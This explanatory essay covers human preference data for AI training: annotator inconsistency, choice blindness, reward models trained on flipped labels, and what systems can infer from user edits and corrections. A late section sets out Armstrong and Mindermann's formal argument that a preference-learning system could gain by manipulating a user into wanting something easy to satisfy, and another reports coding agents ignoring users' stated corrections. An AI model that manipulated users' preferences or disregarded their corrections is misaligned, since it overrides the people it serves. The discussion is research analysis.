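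The difference seems to depend on whether an influence looks like a reason. In the fourth experiment, 98 people online were told about a game in which players gave more money to a stranger when there was a webcam above their screen or a drawing of an eye on it. People were more inclined to think the players would know that the webcam had influenced them (3.91 out of 6) than that the eye had (2.71). The last experiment was about when people know they are going to move. Of those who understood the description, 68% thought that by the time the brain activity that causes movement began, they would know they were going to flex their wrist. Only 19% thought so about flinching from a picture of a spider.

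Kozuch and Nichols compare people's overconfidence in explaining their decisions to their overconfidence about how zips and flush toilets work. People think they understand these devices until they have to explain them, perhaps because they can see the parts. People can also notice parts of a decision, such as thoughts and intentions, and they rarely find out that their explanation left something out.

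These results make the shoppers' denials in the stocking experiment more puzzling, since people seem to accept that a drawing of an eye could affect someone without her knowing. The shoppers may have been more willing to accept hidden influences on other people's choices than on their own. Nora might likewise agree that people often don't notice the effects of order, but still insist that order made no difference to her.

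### Can a made-up reason be useful?

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that confabulated explanations can have benefits. People often can't identify the real cause of a choice, so the alternative may be to give no explanation. By giving a reason, they can keep seeing themselves as acting for reasons, connect this choice with their others, and let other people question it. If Nora says she took flat A for the light, a friend might ask how bright it is in winter, and Nora might go back and check. This could improve her decision even if the light played no part in her original choice.

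Most of these benefits don't require a false claim, though. Nora could say, "I'm not sure what decided it, but I do like the light", and her friend could still ask about the winter. Bortolotti could reply that people who doubt their own reasons may be less willing to act on them. But a firm explanation can also do harm. If Nora wrongly believes the light decided her choice, she may pay extra for a bright flat next time and then hardly notice the light.

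## How stable are the human judgements that train AI systems?

Companies that build chatbots pay annotators to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, then train the chatbot to give more answers like the ones the annotators picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

People can't read every answer a chatbot produces during training, so the company uses annotators' choices, or labels, to train a reward model. This model scores new answers by predicting what annotators would prefer.

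### From comparisons to scores

The reward model gives each answer a numerical reward and predicts annotators' choices with the random utility model, using rewards in place of utilities. For each label, the training procedure calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. It then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty. Suppose answer A's reward is 1.73 higher than answer B's, so the model gives A an 85% chance of being picked. If the annotator picks A, the penalty is 0.16 and the rewards change little. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.90 and they change much more. Over many similar comparisons, the difference in rewards settles at 1.73 if annotators pick A 85% of the time.

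In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind this method: annotators have a preference between the answers, the task reveals that preference without distorting it, and combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the right answer. The random utility model allows for some inconsistency, since it predicts that annotators will pick B 15% of the time. But it treats every choice as evidence about the merits of the two answers, even when something else determined the choice.

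### Ten people, three days later

In the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest from a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants supplied facts about themselves and questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. An AI model then answered each question twice, once with access to some of those facts and once without. Participants said whether one answer was much better or slightly better than the other, or whether the two were about the same.

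Ten of them came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. The last column of the table shows how well anyone could predict their single choices, using the same limits as for repeated gambles:

| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Agreement | Best predictor scores between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74% and 85% |
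| One answer slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59% and 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68% and 80% |

If these limits are right, no reward model could predict more than about 80% of such choices, however much data it had. The researchers trained their own reward model only on strong preferences. It predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it had not learned from, close to the 73.9% that people repeated.

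The limits are rough, though, because with 75 comparisons the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. That range should be wider, since only ten people made all the comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, although people choosing between other things have also changed their minds more often when they felt less confident. The researchers also selected pairs in which the answers differed substantially, so the pairs weren't typical.

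The limits also assume that people have only two options, but people could also call the answers "about the same". All 75 first judgements favoured one answer over the other, so anyone who later called the two about the same counted as disagreeing. If half of the 24 disagreements were of this kind, and each counted as half an agreement, the rate of agreement would be 76% and the upper limit on prediction would rise from 80% to 86%.

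### Conflicting scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer various requests. The researchers used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

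Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers. Nearly all the others had the same question but different answers, which may have deserved different scores. The rate also depends heavily on how the pairs are counted, since an appendix gives 54.9% for PRISM at the same level of similarity, based on 43,933 pairs.

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. The 673 comparisons come from 100 people and only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers expected people to score four of those pairs differently. In one of the four, the first request asked how a school records its students' grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps. People gave a clearly higher score to the request the researchers had classified as more harmful in about 106 comparisons. So more than 40% of the 240 supposed inconsistencies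 were differences the researchers expected.

The other three pairs are a fairer test, because the researchers judged that each pair contained the same request in different words. People's two scores were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the version that mentioned ignoring alarms scored 14.9 points higher on average, so people may have seen a real difference between the two.

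The 15-point threshold can also label many pairs of scores inconsistent even if people are fairly steady. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in people's scores, and on a bell curve, 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the average. If someone's opinion never changes but each score she gives includes a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, her two scores will still be at least 15 points apart 29% of the time.

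Larger gaps are better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues also tried a threshold of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each person. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 5% of pairs would exceed that threshold, but 14.7% of pairs in a looser set from PluriHarms did. So ordinary noise seems unlikely to explain all the large gaps, although some could again reflect real differences between the requests.

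### Forty-four cases sorted by hand

To find out why people changed their scores, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given different scores to identical answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one as a genuine but unsettled opinion.

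One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers considered a non-attitude. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

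But these categories depend mostly on what people were judging. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks ended up in that category. The same remark may also deserve different scores at different points in a conversation. Because the researchers examined only cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points, we can't tell from these 44 cases how often people gave an identical answer the same score twice.

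### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Here they measured inconsistency differently, by grouping the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculating how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's scores.

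This measure doesn't include repeat ratings of the same request. If someone thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others dangerous, her scores will vary a lot within the theme, even if she would give every request the same score again.

The half of the annotators who varied less rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the more variable half therefore makes the verdicts stricter, whether or not the remaining annotators are more reliable. In a simulation with panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the steadier half, and 11 changed when they came only from the more variable half. The two groups disagree about harm, but these results don't show which group is right. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether removing the more variable annotators would improve a reward model.

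### Annotators who didn't notice a swap

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested annotators for choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After ten of the comparisons, they saw a page where they had to explain their choice. Six of these pages showed the answer they had picked, and the other four showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one". People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

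One person picked an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. When the answer they had rejected appeared in its place, they praised it for giving "specific and accurate information", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, so the recorded labels were still the ones they meant to give, and the result doesn't show that any were wrong. The experiment tests whether people remember what they picked and examines how they justify a choice. Wu would have had to repeat the comparison to find out whether they would pick the same answer again.

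The experiment also differed from ordinary annotation, as Wu acknowledges. Annotators usually choose without writing a reason, and professional systems often keep both answers on the screen. Wu argues that the training data ends up equally corrupted whether people miss a swap or notice it and keep quiet, but that would be true only if something in the system actually replaced their choices.

Many of the annotators still seemed to have some memory of their choice, like the investors who went on praising their original pension fund. AI models classified the annotators' explanations, with manual checks. They found that 34.5% matched the answer the annotator had originally chosen, 21% matched the swapped one, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. In the remaining 9%, people objected to the swap. Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

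Wu also found that participants picked the same answer as the dataset's original annotators in only 56.1% of comparisons, not much better than a coin flip. But this isn't a measure of stability either, because two people can disagree even if each would make the same choice every time.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, chosen at random from 160,800 comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Wu then tested how often each model gave the higher reward to the answer that annotators had picked in 8,552 other comparisons. These are the results for the smaller of two kinds of model:

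| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's favourite changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average gap between the rewards for the picked and rejected answers shrank much sooner. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one.

The random utility model helps to explain why accuracy held up better than the gap. If annotators pick A with probability p, and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes

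p × (1 - s) + (1 - p) × s

With p = 0.85, this share falls to 78% when 10% of labels are reversed and to 64% when 30% are. A's lead shrinks from 1.73 to 1.27 and then to 0.58, but A stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. With unlimited data, random errors would therefore make the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks higher, and accuracy depends only on that ranking. The table shows that errors also change some rankings when data is limited.

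To see whether this matters in use, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. Wu then scored the picks with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer, until at 50% there was no improvement. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a company that looked only at those scores would miss the problem. Because the unaltered labels contain errors too, the test shows how far the models moved from those labels, which isn't quite the same as how far they moved from what people want.

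When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward, the signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu finds this worrying because people are probably least reliable when two options are close. However, Wu reversed every label in the closest 30%, whereas annotators who guessed on those pairs would get about half of them right, so only about 15% of all the labels would be wrong.

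### What makes a judgement repeatable?

People can judge chatbots' answers more steadily than these results might suggest. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. They first rated overall similarity, and a day later they rated similarity of meaning and of form separately. In each round, everyone saw three pairs twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, which gave 24 repeats of each kind of rating. People repeated their first rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and otherwise changed it by only one point.

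Differences between the tests explain some of the contrast with the memory experiment. The repeats here came in the same round, sometimes only about a dozen items later, so people may have remembered their ratings. Qiu and colleagues also treated a one-point change as small, while in the memory experiment a one-step change, from "slightly better" to "about the same", counted as a disagreement.

But the question was probably also easier to answer consistently. The annotators could refer to worked examples, and only had to say how alike two answers were, not which was better.

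*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) also found that people's judgements were more stable when the question was concrete. In the experiment, 25 people labelled which of 20 techniques of social influence appeared in 30 dialogues, then labelled the same dialogues again after two weeks of working on others. On average, they kept about 65% of their labels. They kept about 75% for techniques with clear signs in behaviour, such as flattery, but only 41% for the vaguer technique of "liking". Psychologists and communication experts were more consistent than teachers, parents and adolescents.

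Some of these changes may have been improvements. AI models trained on the second set of labels matched the labels on the other dialogues slightly better than models trained on the first set. With 30 examples, the score was 0.536 rather than 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match. The gain is small, and it may only reflect habits the annotators had settled into, which also shaped their labels on the other dialogues. Still, a company that removed every annotator who changed their mind might lose some of those who had learned the most.

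Annotators can give the same judgement every time and still be wrong, or be judging something different from each other. In the similarity experiment, annotators were most consistent with themselves when they rated meaning, but that was also where they agreed with each other least. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could make the same choices every time they were asked, so a retest wouldn't reveal the difference.

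### What averaging can't remove

The usual defence of current methods is that inconsistent judgements average out. If each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five annotators is right 84% of the time and a vote of 25 is right 98% of the time. Reward models get a similar benefit even when each pair has only one label, because they learn from many related pairs. This fits Wu's finding that reversing a tenth of the labels at random lowered accuracy by less than one point.

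On this view, even non-attitudes do little harm. If annotators with no opinion choose at random, about half will pick each answer, and the reward model will correctly learn that neither is preferred.

Developers can also use richer models of noise, which estimate each annotator's reliability and each comparison's difficulty, and give unreliable labels less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these tools but think different problems need different remedies. A company can leave out the labels of people who have no opinion, but it needs to ask a better question if the wording is swaying people, and fix the instructions if people misunderstand the task.

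Adding annotators helps correct independent errors, but it makes errors that most annotators share more likely to prevail. Suppose 60% of annotators pick the longer of two answers even though the shorter one is better. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators will pick the longer answer 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so 98% of the time.

Richer noise models don't solve this problem by themselves, because a shared bias towards longer answers produces the same labels as a real preference for them. A model that estimates reliability from agreement with the majority could make the problem worse, since it would give less weight to the people who rightly picked the shorter answer.

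Careful design can remove some shared errors. If annotators tend to pick the answer on the left, the company can put each answer on the left half the time, and the effect will cancel out. The effects of the question itself are harder to deal with. People sometimes choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other, and annotators might likewise pick one answer in a comparison but give the other a higher score. If every annotator only compares answers, averaging their choices won't reveal this conflict.

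Checking for unstable judgements would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. To also find errors that annotators share, a company would have to vary the wording and ask for both comparisons and scores. It would still miss mistakes that people make regardless of how they are asked, such as trusting a confident answer that none of them can check.

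## What can a system infer when a user corrects it?

Suppose Nora asks an AI assistant to draft a letter to her letting agent about a broken boiler, and deletes the second paragraph before sending it. Her deletion is a correction, meaning a change or objection to what the system has done. She made it because she needed the letter, not because she was paid to judge the draft, as an annotator would be.

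The deletion shows that she preferred the letter without the paragraph, enough to bother removing it. It doesn't show why, or whether she would do the same in another letter. If she had left the paragraph in, the assistant could have inferred even less, because she might have disliked it but not enough to delete it. A system that counts all unedited text as approved will therefore overestimate how happy its users are.

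### Why did she delete the paragraph?

Say the assistant starts by assuming a 0.4 chance that Nora finds the paragraph too long, a 0.4 chance that she finds its tone wrong, and a 0.2 chance that nothing about it bothers her. She would delete it with probability 0.6 in either of the first two cases and with probability 0.2, on a whim, in the third.

To update these chances, multiply each one by the probability of what Nora did, then divide by the total so that they add up to 1. For length, this gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, out of a total of 0.52, or about 0.46. Now suppose she also says "too long". The assistant repeats the calculation, using how likely she would be to say this in each case:

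| Cause | At the start | After the deletion | Chance she says "too long" | After she says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Wrong tone | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Whim | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The deletion makes a whim less likely but leaves length and tone equally likely. Her explanation makes length the more likely cause, but only because she is more likely to complain about length when length is the problem. If she always said "too long" because it sounds politer than criticising the tone, her explanation would change nothing. People report fairly accurately how they weigh features they can see, but often miss other influences, so the 0.8 and 0.2 are optimistic for some kinds of correction.

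Repeating the same test wouldn't show whether length or tone was the problem either. If Nora deleted a second paragraph with the same length and tone, the chance of a whim would fall to about 0.03, but the chances of length and tone would each rise to 0.49. The assistant would do better to change one thing at a time. It could offer a shorter paragraph in the same tone, which she might keep with probability 0.9 if length had been the problem, 0.4 if tone had, and 0.8 if neither had. If she kept it without explaining anything, the chance that length was the problem would rise from 0.46 to 0.63. If she had also said "too long", it would rise to 0.83.

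Some corrections reveal little about taste because they supply a fact. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, tested whether AI models could predict the next change a user would ask for, using 1,136 real conversations with ChatGPT. The best model made five guesses for each conversation, and at least one matched the real request 47% of the time. Five popular stock requests, the same for every conversation, managed 17%. When the request contained nothing new, the best model succeeded in 57% of cases, but when it added new information, only 18%. One user, for example, wanted an email about a training session to mention that the team's regular Monday meeting could host it. No knowledge of the user's tastes would have helped there, and a system that filed the request as a liking for Monday meetings would have learned the wrong thing. (Another AI model judged which guesses matched, and nobody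 tested the suggestions on users.)

### The same behaviour, opposite goals

Somebody had to supply the assistant's starting probabilities, because it couldn't work them out just by watching Nora, however long it watched. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to establish what someone wants.

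They describe a person by two things. The reward function, R, says how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. If π is her behaviour in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

Even a perfect model of a person's behaviour (π) would not be enough to recover what they want (R). Suppose Nora always shortens her letters. She may want short letters and act sensibly, want long letters and always act against that preference, or not care about letters at all and shorten them by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour.

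The reversed description always exists. Define a planner -p that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(-p)(-R) = p(R) = π

This ambiguity is worse than the familiar problem that utilities have no natural zero or unit. Changing the unit doesn't affect Nora's ranking of letters, but changing the sign reverses it. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, it can't rule out goals for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

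When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. On this measure, the reversed description is about as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs. The description in which Nora wants nothing is among the simplest. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify each of her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she would pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and their arguments are mostly informal. But the problem remains even if they are wrong about this, because the reversed description would still be about as simple as the original.

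To choose between the descriptions, a system needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. The random utility model assumes that people choose what they like better more often than not, and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the possibility that Nora always defeats her own purposes. But the assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If Nora favours whichever flat she saw last, a system that relied on the model would wrongly conclude that she values a flat more for being shown last.

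Evidence about how someone decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he has been betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that she will lose. Her call fits both explanations, but anyone who could see her reasoning would know which goal she had. For a human Alice, this would require interpreting the processes in her brain, which is an unsolved problem.

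What the user says about her goal is also evidence, if we assume that what people say they want is usually sincere and roughly right. That assumption is fairly modest, and people make it about each other every day.

### Learning from edits

Systems that learn from edits make assumptions of this kind. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edit can serve as three different kinds of lesson:

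- The edited text is an example to imitate.
- The user prefers the edited text to the original.
- The amount of editing is a cost, which the system should learn to reduce.

Their theory assumes that edits tend to improve the text by the user's own standards. If one version of a letter is three times as likely as another under Nora's ideal way of writing, she must be three times as likely to change the worse version into the better one as to do the reverse. This allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If Nora makes her letters ruder whenever she is angry and regrets it the next day, the theory implies that she wants them to be rude.

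The theory predicts that imitation works best when users finish the job. If Nora fixes only the worst sentence, her version is still a poor example to copy, though it remains better than the original. Misra and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails. In some of the training data, users made every change they wanted, and in the rest they made only some. The table shows how much editing the results later needed, relative to the length of the system's text:

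| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Do both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Train several ways, then switch to whichever needs least editing | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

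Imitation reduced the editing that summaries needed by almost half when users had made all the changes they wanted, but it barely helped when they had made only some of them. No method was best in every case. For summaries, combining the two lessons worked far better than using either alone, but this was not true for emails.

All of these users were AI models following fixed lists of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". Unlike Nora, they never changed a preference or invented one while reading the draft. The results therefore show that the methods can recover preferences that already exist and don't change. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people for later. They also didn't test learning from the size of the edits alone, because it was hard to implement. That approach also has a weakness, because removing the word "not" is a tiny edit that may matter more than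 rewriting a page.

Users often object to an answer instead of editing it. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), someone asks whether water is wet, tells the chatbot to answer yes or no, and then has to write "I said YES or NO only." The paper's method compares how probable the model finds each word of its original answer before and after it takes the complaint into account. Words that become less probable count as mistakes, and training makes them rarer. But if the model misreads the complaint, training will discourage the wrong words.

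### How far does a correction reach?

Nora may want all her letters shorter, only letters to her agent, or only this one. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied what happens to such corrections in later tasks. From 32 very long records of people working with AI coding agents, they collected 142 cases in which an agent had gone against a user's correction. They built 19 new tasks from these, with 29 checks of whether an agent now did what the user had asked, such as deleting temporary files. They ran six AI models on the tasks:

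| What the agent had to go on | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the rules drawn from past corrections, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit scope and checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

So the agents often had the correction available and still didn't follow it. Some even repeated the rule in their plans. A user who sees the same mistake again may conclude that the system misunderstood her, even if it stored her wish correctly and failed to act on it. The last row combines two changes, spelling out the scope and checking the work, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. In further tests, the full TellOnce system broke fewer preferences than every system it was compared with, but the users were simulated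 and their preferences came with written conditions and exceptions.

A system can also apply a preference too widely. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*MemBubble*, 2026) extracted 1,000 preferences from real conversations, then asked AI models questions on the same subject in a different situation, where several answers would have been reasonable. In their example, a user who once complained about immigration later asks for local news, and an assistant that remembers the complaint may keep suggesting negative stories about foreigners.

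The researchers collected ten answers to each question and grouped those that amounted to the same thing. If p is the share of answers in each group, the variety of the answers is their entropy:

H = -Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is 0 if all ten answers are equivalent and 1 if they split evenly into two groups. Across six models and five memory systems, entropy was 34.7% lower with a memory system than when the model received the user's whole history. With memory, all ten answers were equivalent for about 34% of questions, compared with 6% when the model had no information about the user.

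The whole history contained the same preference but hardly reduced variety on average. A remark probably has more influence when a memory system picks it out than when it sits among many others. Summarising the remark isn't the only cause, since a simple system that retrieved the original conversations also cut entropy, by 23% compared with no memory. Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers suited users, and less variety can be an improvement, as when a vegetarian is shown only vegetarian recipes. But they deliberately chose questions outside the situation the preference came from, so much of the narrowing looks like the result of applying the preference too broadly.

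*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people organise seminars and turns their edits into written policies, whose scope they can see and change. In one example, a speaker asks to present by Zoom, which no policy covers, so the system asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed". The system then adds a general rule and applies it to the next speaker who asks. The organiser may have meant to make an exception for one busy professor, but he can see the rule and narrow it. Ten people who tried the system over two days became more comfortable handing tasks to it and relied on it more, but still wanted control over unusual cases. Their greater comfort doesn't show that the policies matched what they wanted.

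### Showing people what the system inferred

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether people can improve a system's inferences by editing them. They start from the problem that options differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes rather than names that come early in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons.

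Their method narrows the possibilities before anyone makes a choice:

1. A language model reads pairs of options and writes reasons why someone might choose each.
2. It condenses the reasons into a short list of named features. The ten for films include emotional depth, action intensity and humour.
3. It compares options on each feature, and a statistical model uses the results to locate that feature among the 4,096 numbers that represent an option.
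4. The preference model estimates weights for the named features only.

After each choice, the system can then tell the person what it inferred, in sentences such as "You prioritize moral integrity". If she edits these sentences, her edits imply a second set of weights. The system looks for the weights that minimise

penalty for mispredicted choices + (λ/2) × (size of weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from weights implied by edits)²

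Here λ discourages extreme weights, and μ says how far to trust the edits. If μ is 0, they make no difference.

In two preregistered experiments, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and 449 each made 20 choices between films. One group in each experiment only made choices. A second group saw three inferences after each choice and could keep or remove each one. A third group could move each inference along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The researchers tested each model by fitting it to all but one of a person's choices and predicting the one left out.

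They compared ten named features with ten random ones in the group that only chose. In the other two groups, they compared the same named features with and without the edits. The table gives the gain in accuracy in percentage points, first with values of λ and μ tuned afterwards, then with the values the system used during the experiment:

| What changed | Dilemmas, tuned | Films, tuned | Dilemmas, as run | Films, as run |
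|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 | +7.3 | +4.6 |
| Adding keep-or-remove edits | +4.5 | -0.7 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Adding edits on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

Limiting the model to plausible reasons, which is itself a normative assumption, produced larger gains than the participants' later corrections.

The edits helped less reliably. A gain of 4.5 points is a little less than one extra correct prediction in 20. Edits significantly improved accuracy in three of the four groups with the tuned values, but in only one with the values used live. The tuning was fair, because the researchers chose the values using some participants and tested them on others. But a company would have to run a pilot for each new topic, and Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest including about 50 people. The edits also helped less as the model saw more choices.

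A choice between keeping and removing an inference may be too limited for films. If someone who dislikes action picks an action film for its jokes, she can remove the inference "You love action intensity", but she would need the five-step scale to replace it with the opposite.

In all four groups, participants preferred a summary of their tastes that used their edits to one that didn't. This preference was strong even among the people who could keep or remove inferences about films, whose edits didn't make their profiles more accurate. They may have liked these summaries because they recognised their own edits, or the summaries may have reflected tastes that 20 choices were too few to reveal. Either way, a company can't show that a profile is accurate by asking users whether they agree with it.

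Some of the gains in accuracy may have come from the edits influencing people's later choices rather than from better inference. The sentences appeared after every choice, so someone who had just approved "You love action intensity" may have chosen the next film to match. Explaining a choice can change later ones, and approving an explanation might do so too. Researchers could test this by having people choose again a week later without seeing any inferences.

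### When people click on what they say they don't want

Suppose a news app ranks stories by how likely Nora is to open them. She opens most of the angry political ones, but has told the app to show her fewer. Someone who trusts behaviour will say that the stories she opens show what she really wants, and that she asked for fewer only because it sounds respectable.

But Nora's clicks may not show whether she enjoys these stories or opens them on impulse and regrets it. If she would open 80% of them in either case, both explanations fit her clicks equally well, and a thousand more clicks wouldn't favour one over the other. Her request for fewer is better evidence than all those clicks, unless she would be equally likely to make it either way. Suppose she would make it with probability 0.8 if she regretted reading the stories and 0.3 if she enjoyed them. An app that began with even odds should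 then put the chance of regret at 73%.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this as a case of what Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) call the inversion problem. To infer what someone intends from what she does, a system has to separate her intentions from her habits, impulses and constraints, which a ranking based on clicks does not do.

Most of the people who ordered fruit in Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment took junk food when the snacks arrived, and neither choice showed which snack they would have been glad of later. The app has the same problem with Nora. It could hide the angry stories for a few weeks and then ask whether she wants them back, so that she would at least have tried both versions, but by then her taste for them might have changed.

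### Systems that change what they measure

A system that learns people's preferences may also change them, because it decides what people see. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of advertising that manipulates people into buying a product, after which the system infers that they like it.

They show that a system could have a reason to do this even if it was meant to serve people's original wishes. Suppose it can serve Nora as she is, which is worth 10 by her present wishes. Or it can change her so that she wants something very easy to provide. This leaves her with only 9 by her present wishes, but is worth 200 by the new ones. The system is 99% sure that only her present wishes count, but allows a 1% chance that the new ones would be her real wishes once she had them. The expected value of changing her is

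0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91

This is more than 10, so a system that maximises expected value will change her. The easier the new wishes are to satisfy, the smaller the chance needs to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in situations where she acts badly by that function's standards. This definition separates informative from manipulative advertising only if we already know the reward function, which we can't learn from behaviour. They also admit that the definition has no natural starting point. Under it, a system that fails to make her perfectly rational is also overriding her reward function, and one that took control away from her could count as helping. Some other principle, such as respect for her right to run her own life, has to rule that out. The argument is purely formal, so it shows that a system could have an incentive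 to override people's reward functions, not that existing systems act on it.

A milder version of the problem needs no such calculation. Suppose Nora likes short and long letters equally and accepts half of each kind. After one early deletion, the assistant writes 80 short letters and 20 long ones. She accepts 40 short and 10 long, so a system that counts acceptances will infer that she prefers short letters four to one. Comparing acceptance rates, which are both 50%, avoids this mistake, provided the assistant still offers some long letters. The narrowing that Tan and colleagues found makes this harder, because a memory system that keeps giving the same answer gets no evidence of how she would respond to others. The narrowing could also change her tastes through familiarity, but their experiment had no users, so it can't show whether that happens.

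### Which design choices have evidence behind them?

Developers could collect and use corrections more carefully in several ways. Only one of the six below has a direct test with people of whether it improves a system's predictions, and for most the case rests on indirect evidence:

| Design choice | Evidence for it | Not yet shown by that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show inferences for editing | Two experiments with people, with modest and uneven gains | That the gains last beyond one session |
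| Ask about scope | Ten people in a seminar-planning study; rules with explicit scope helped coding agents | That asking works better than guessing |
| Repeat some items | Annotators often change their answers | That repeats improve the system's predictions |
| Allow "no preference" | Some reversals between gambles fit indifference | That people use the option honestly, not to save effort |
| Record strength | People reverse choices more often when less confident | That strength ratings mean the same from one user to another |
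| Let old corrections expire | Preferences shift somewhat over the years | When, or whether, expiry helps |

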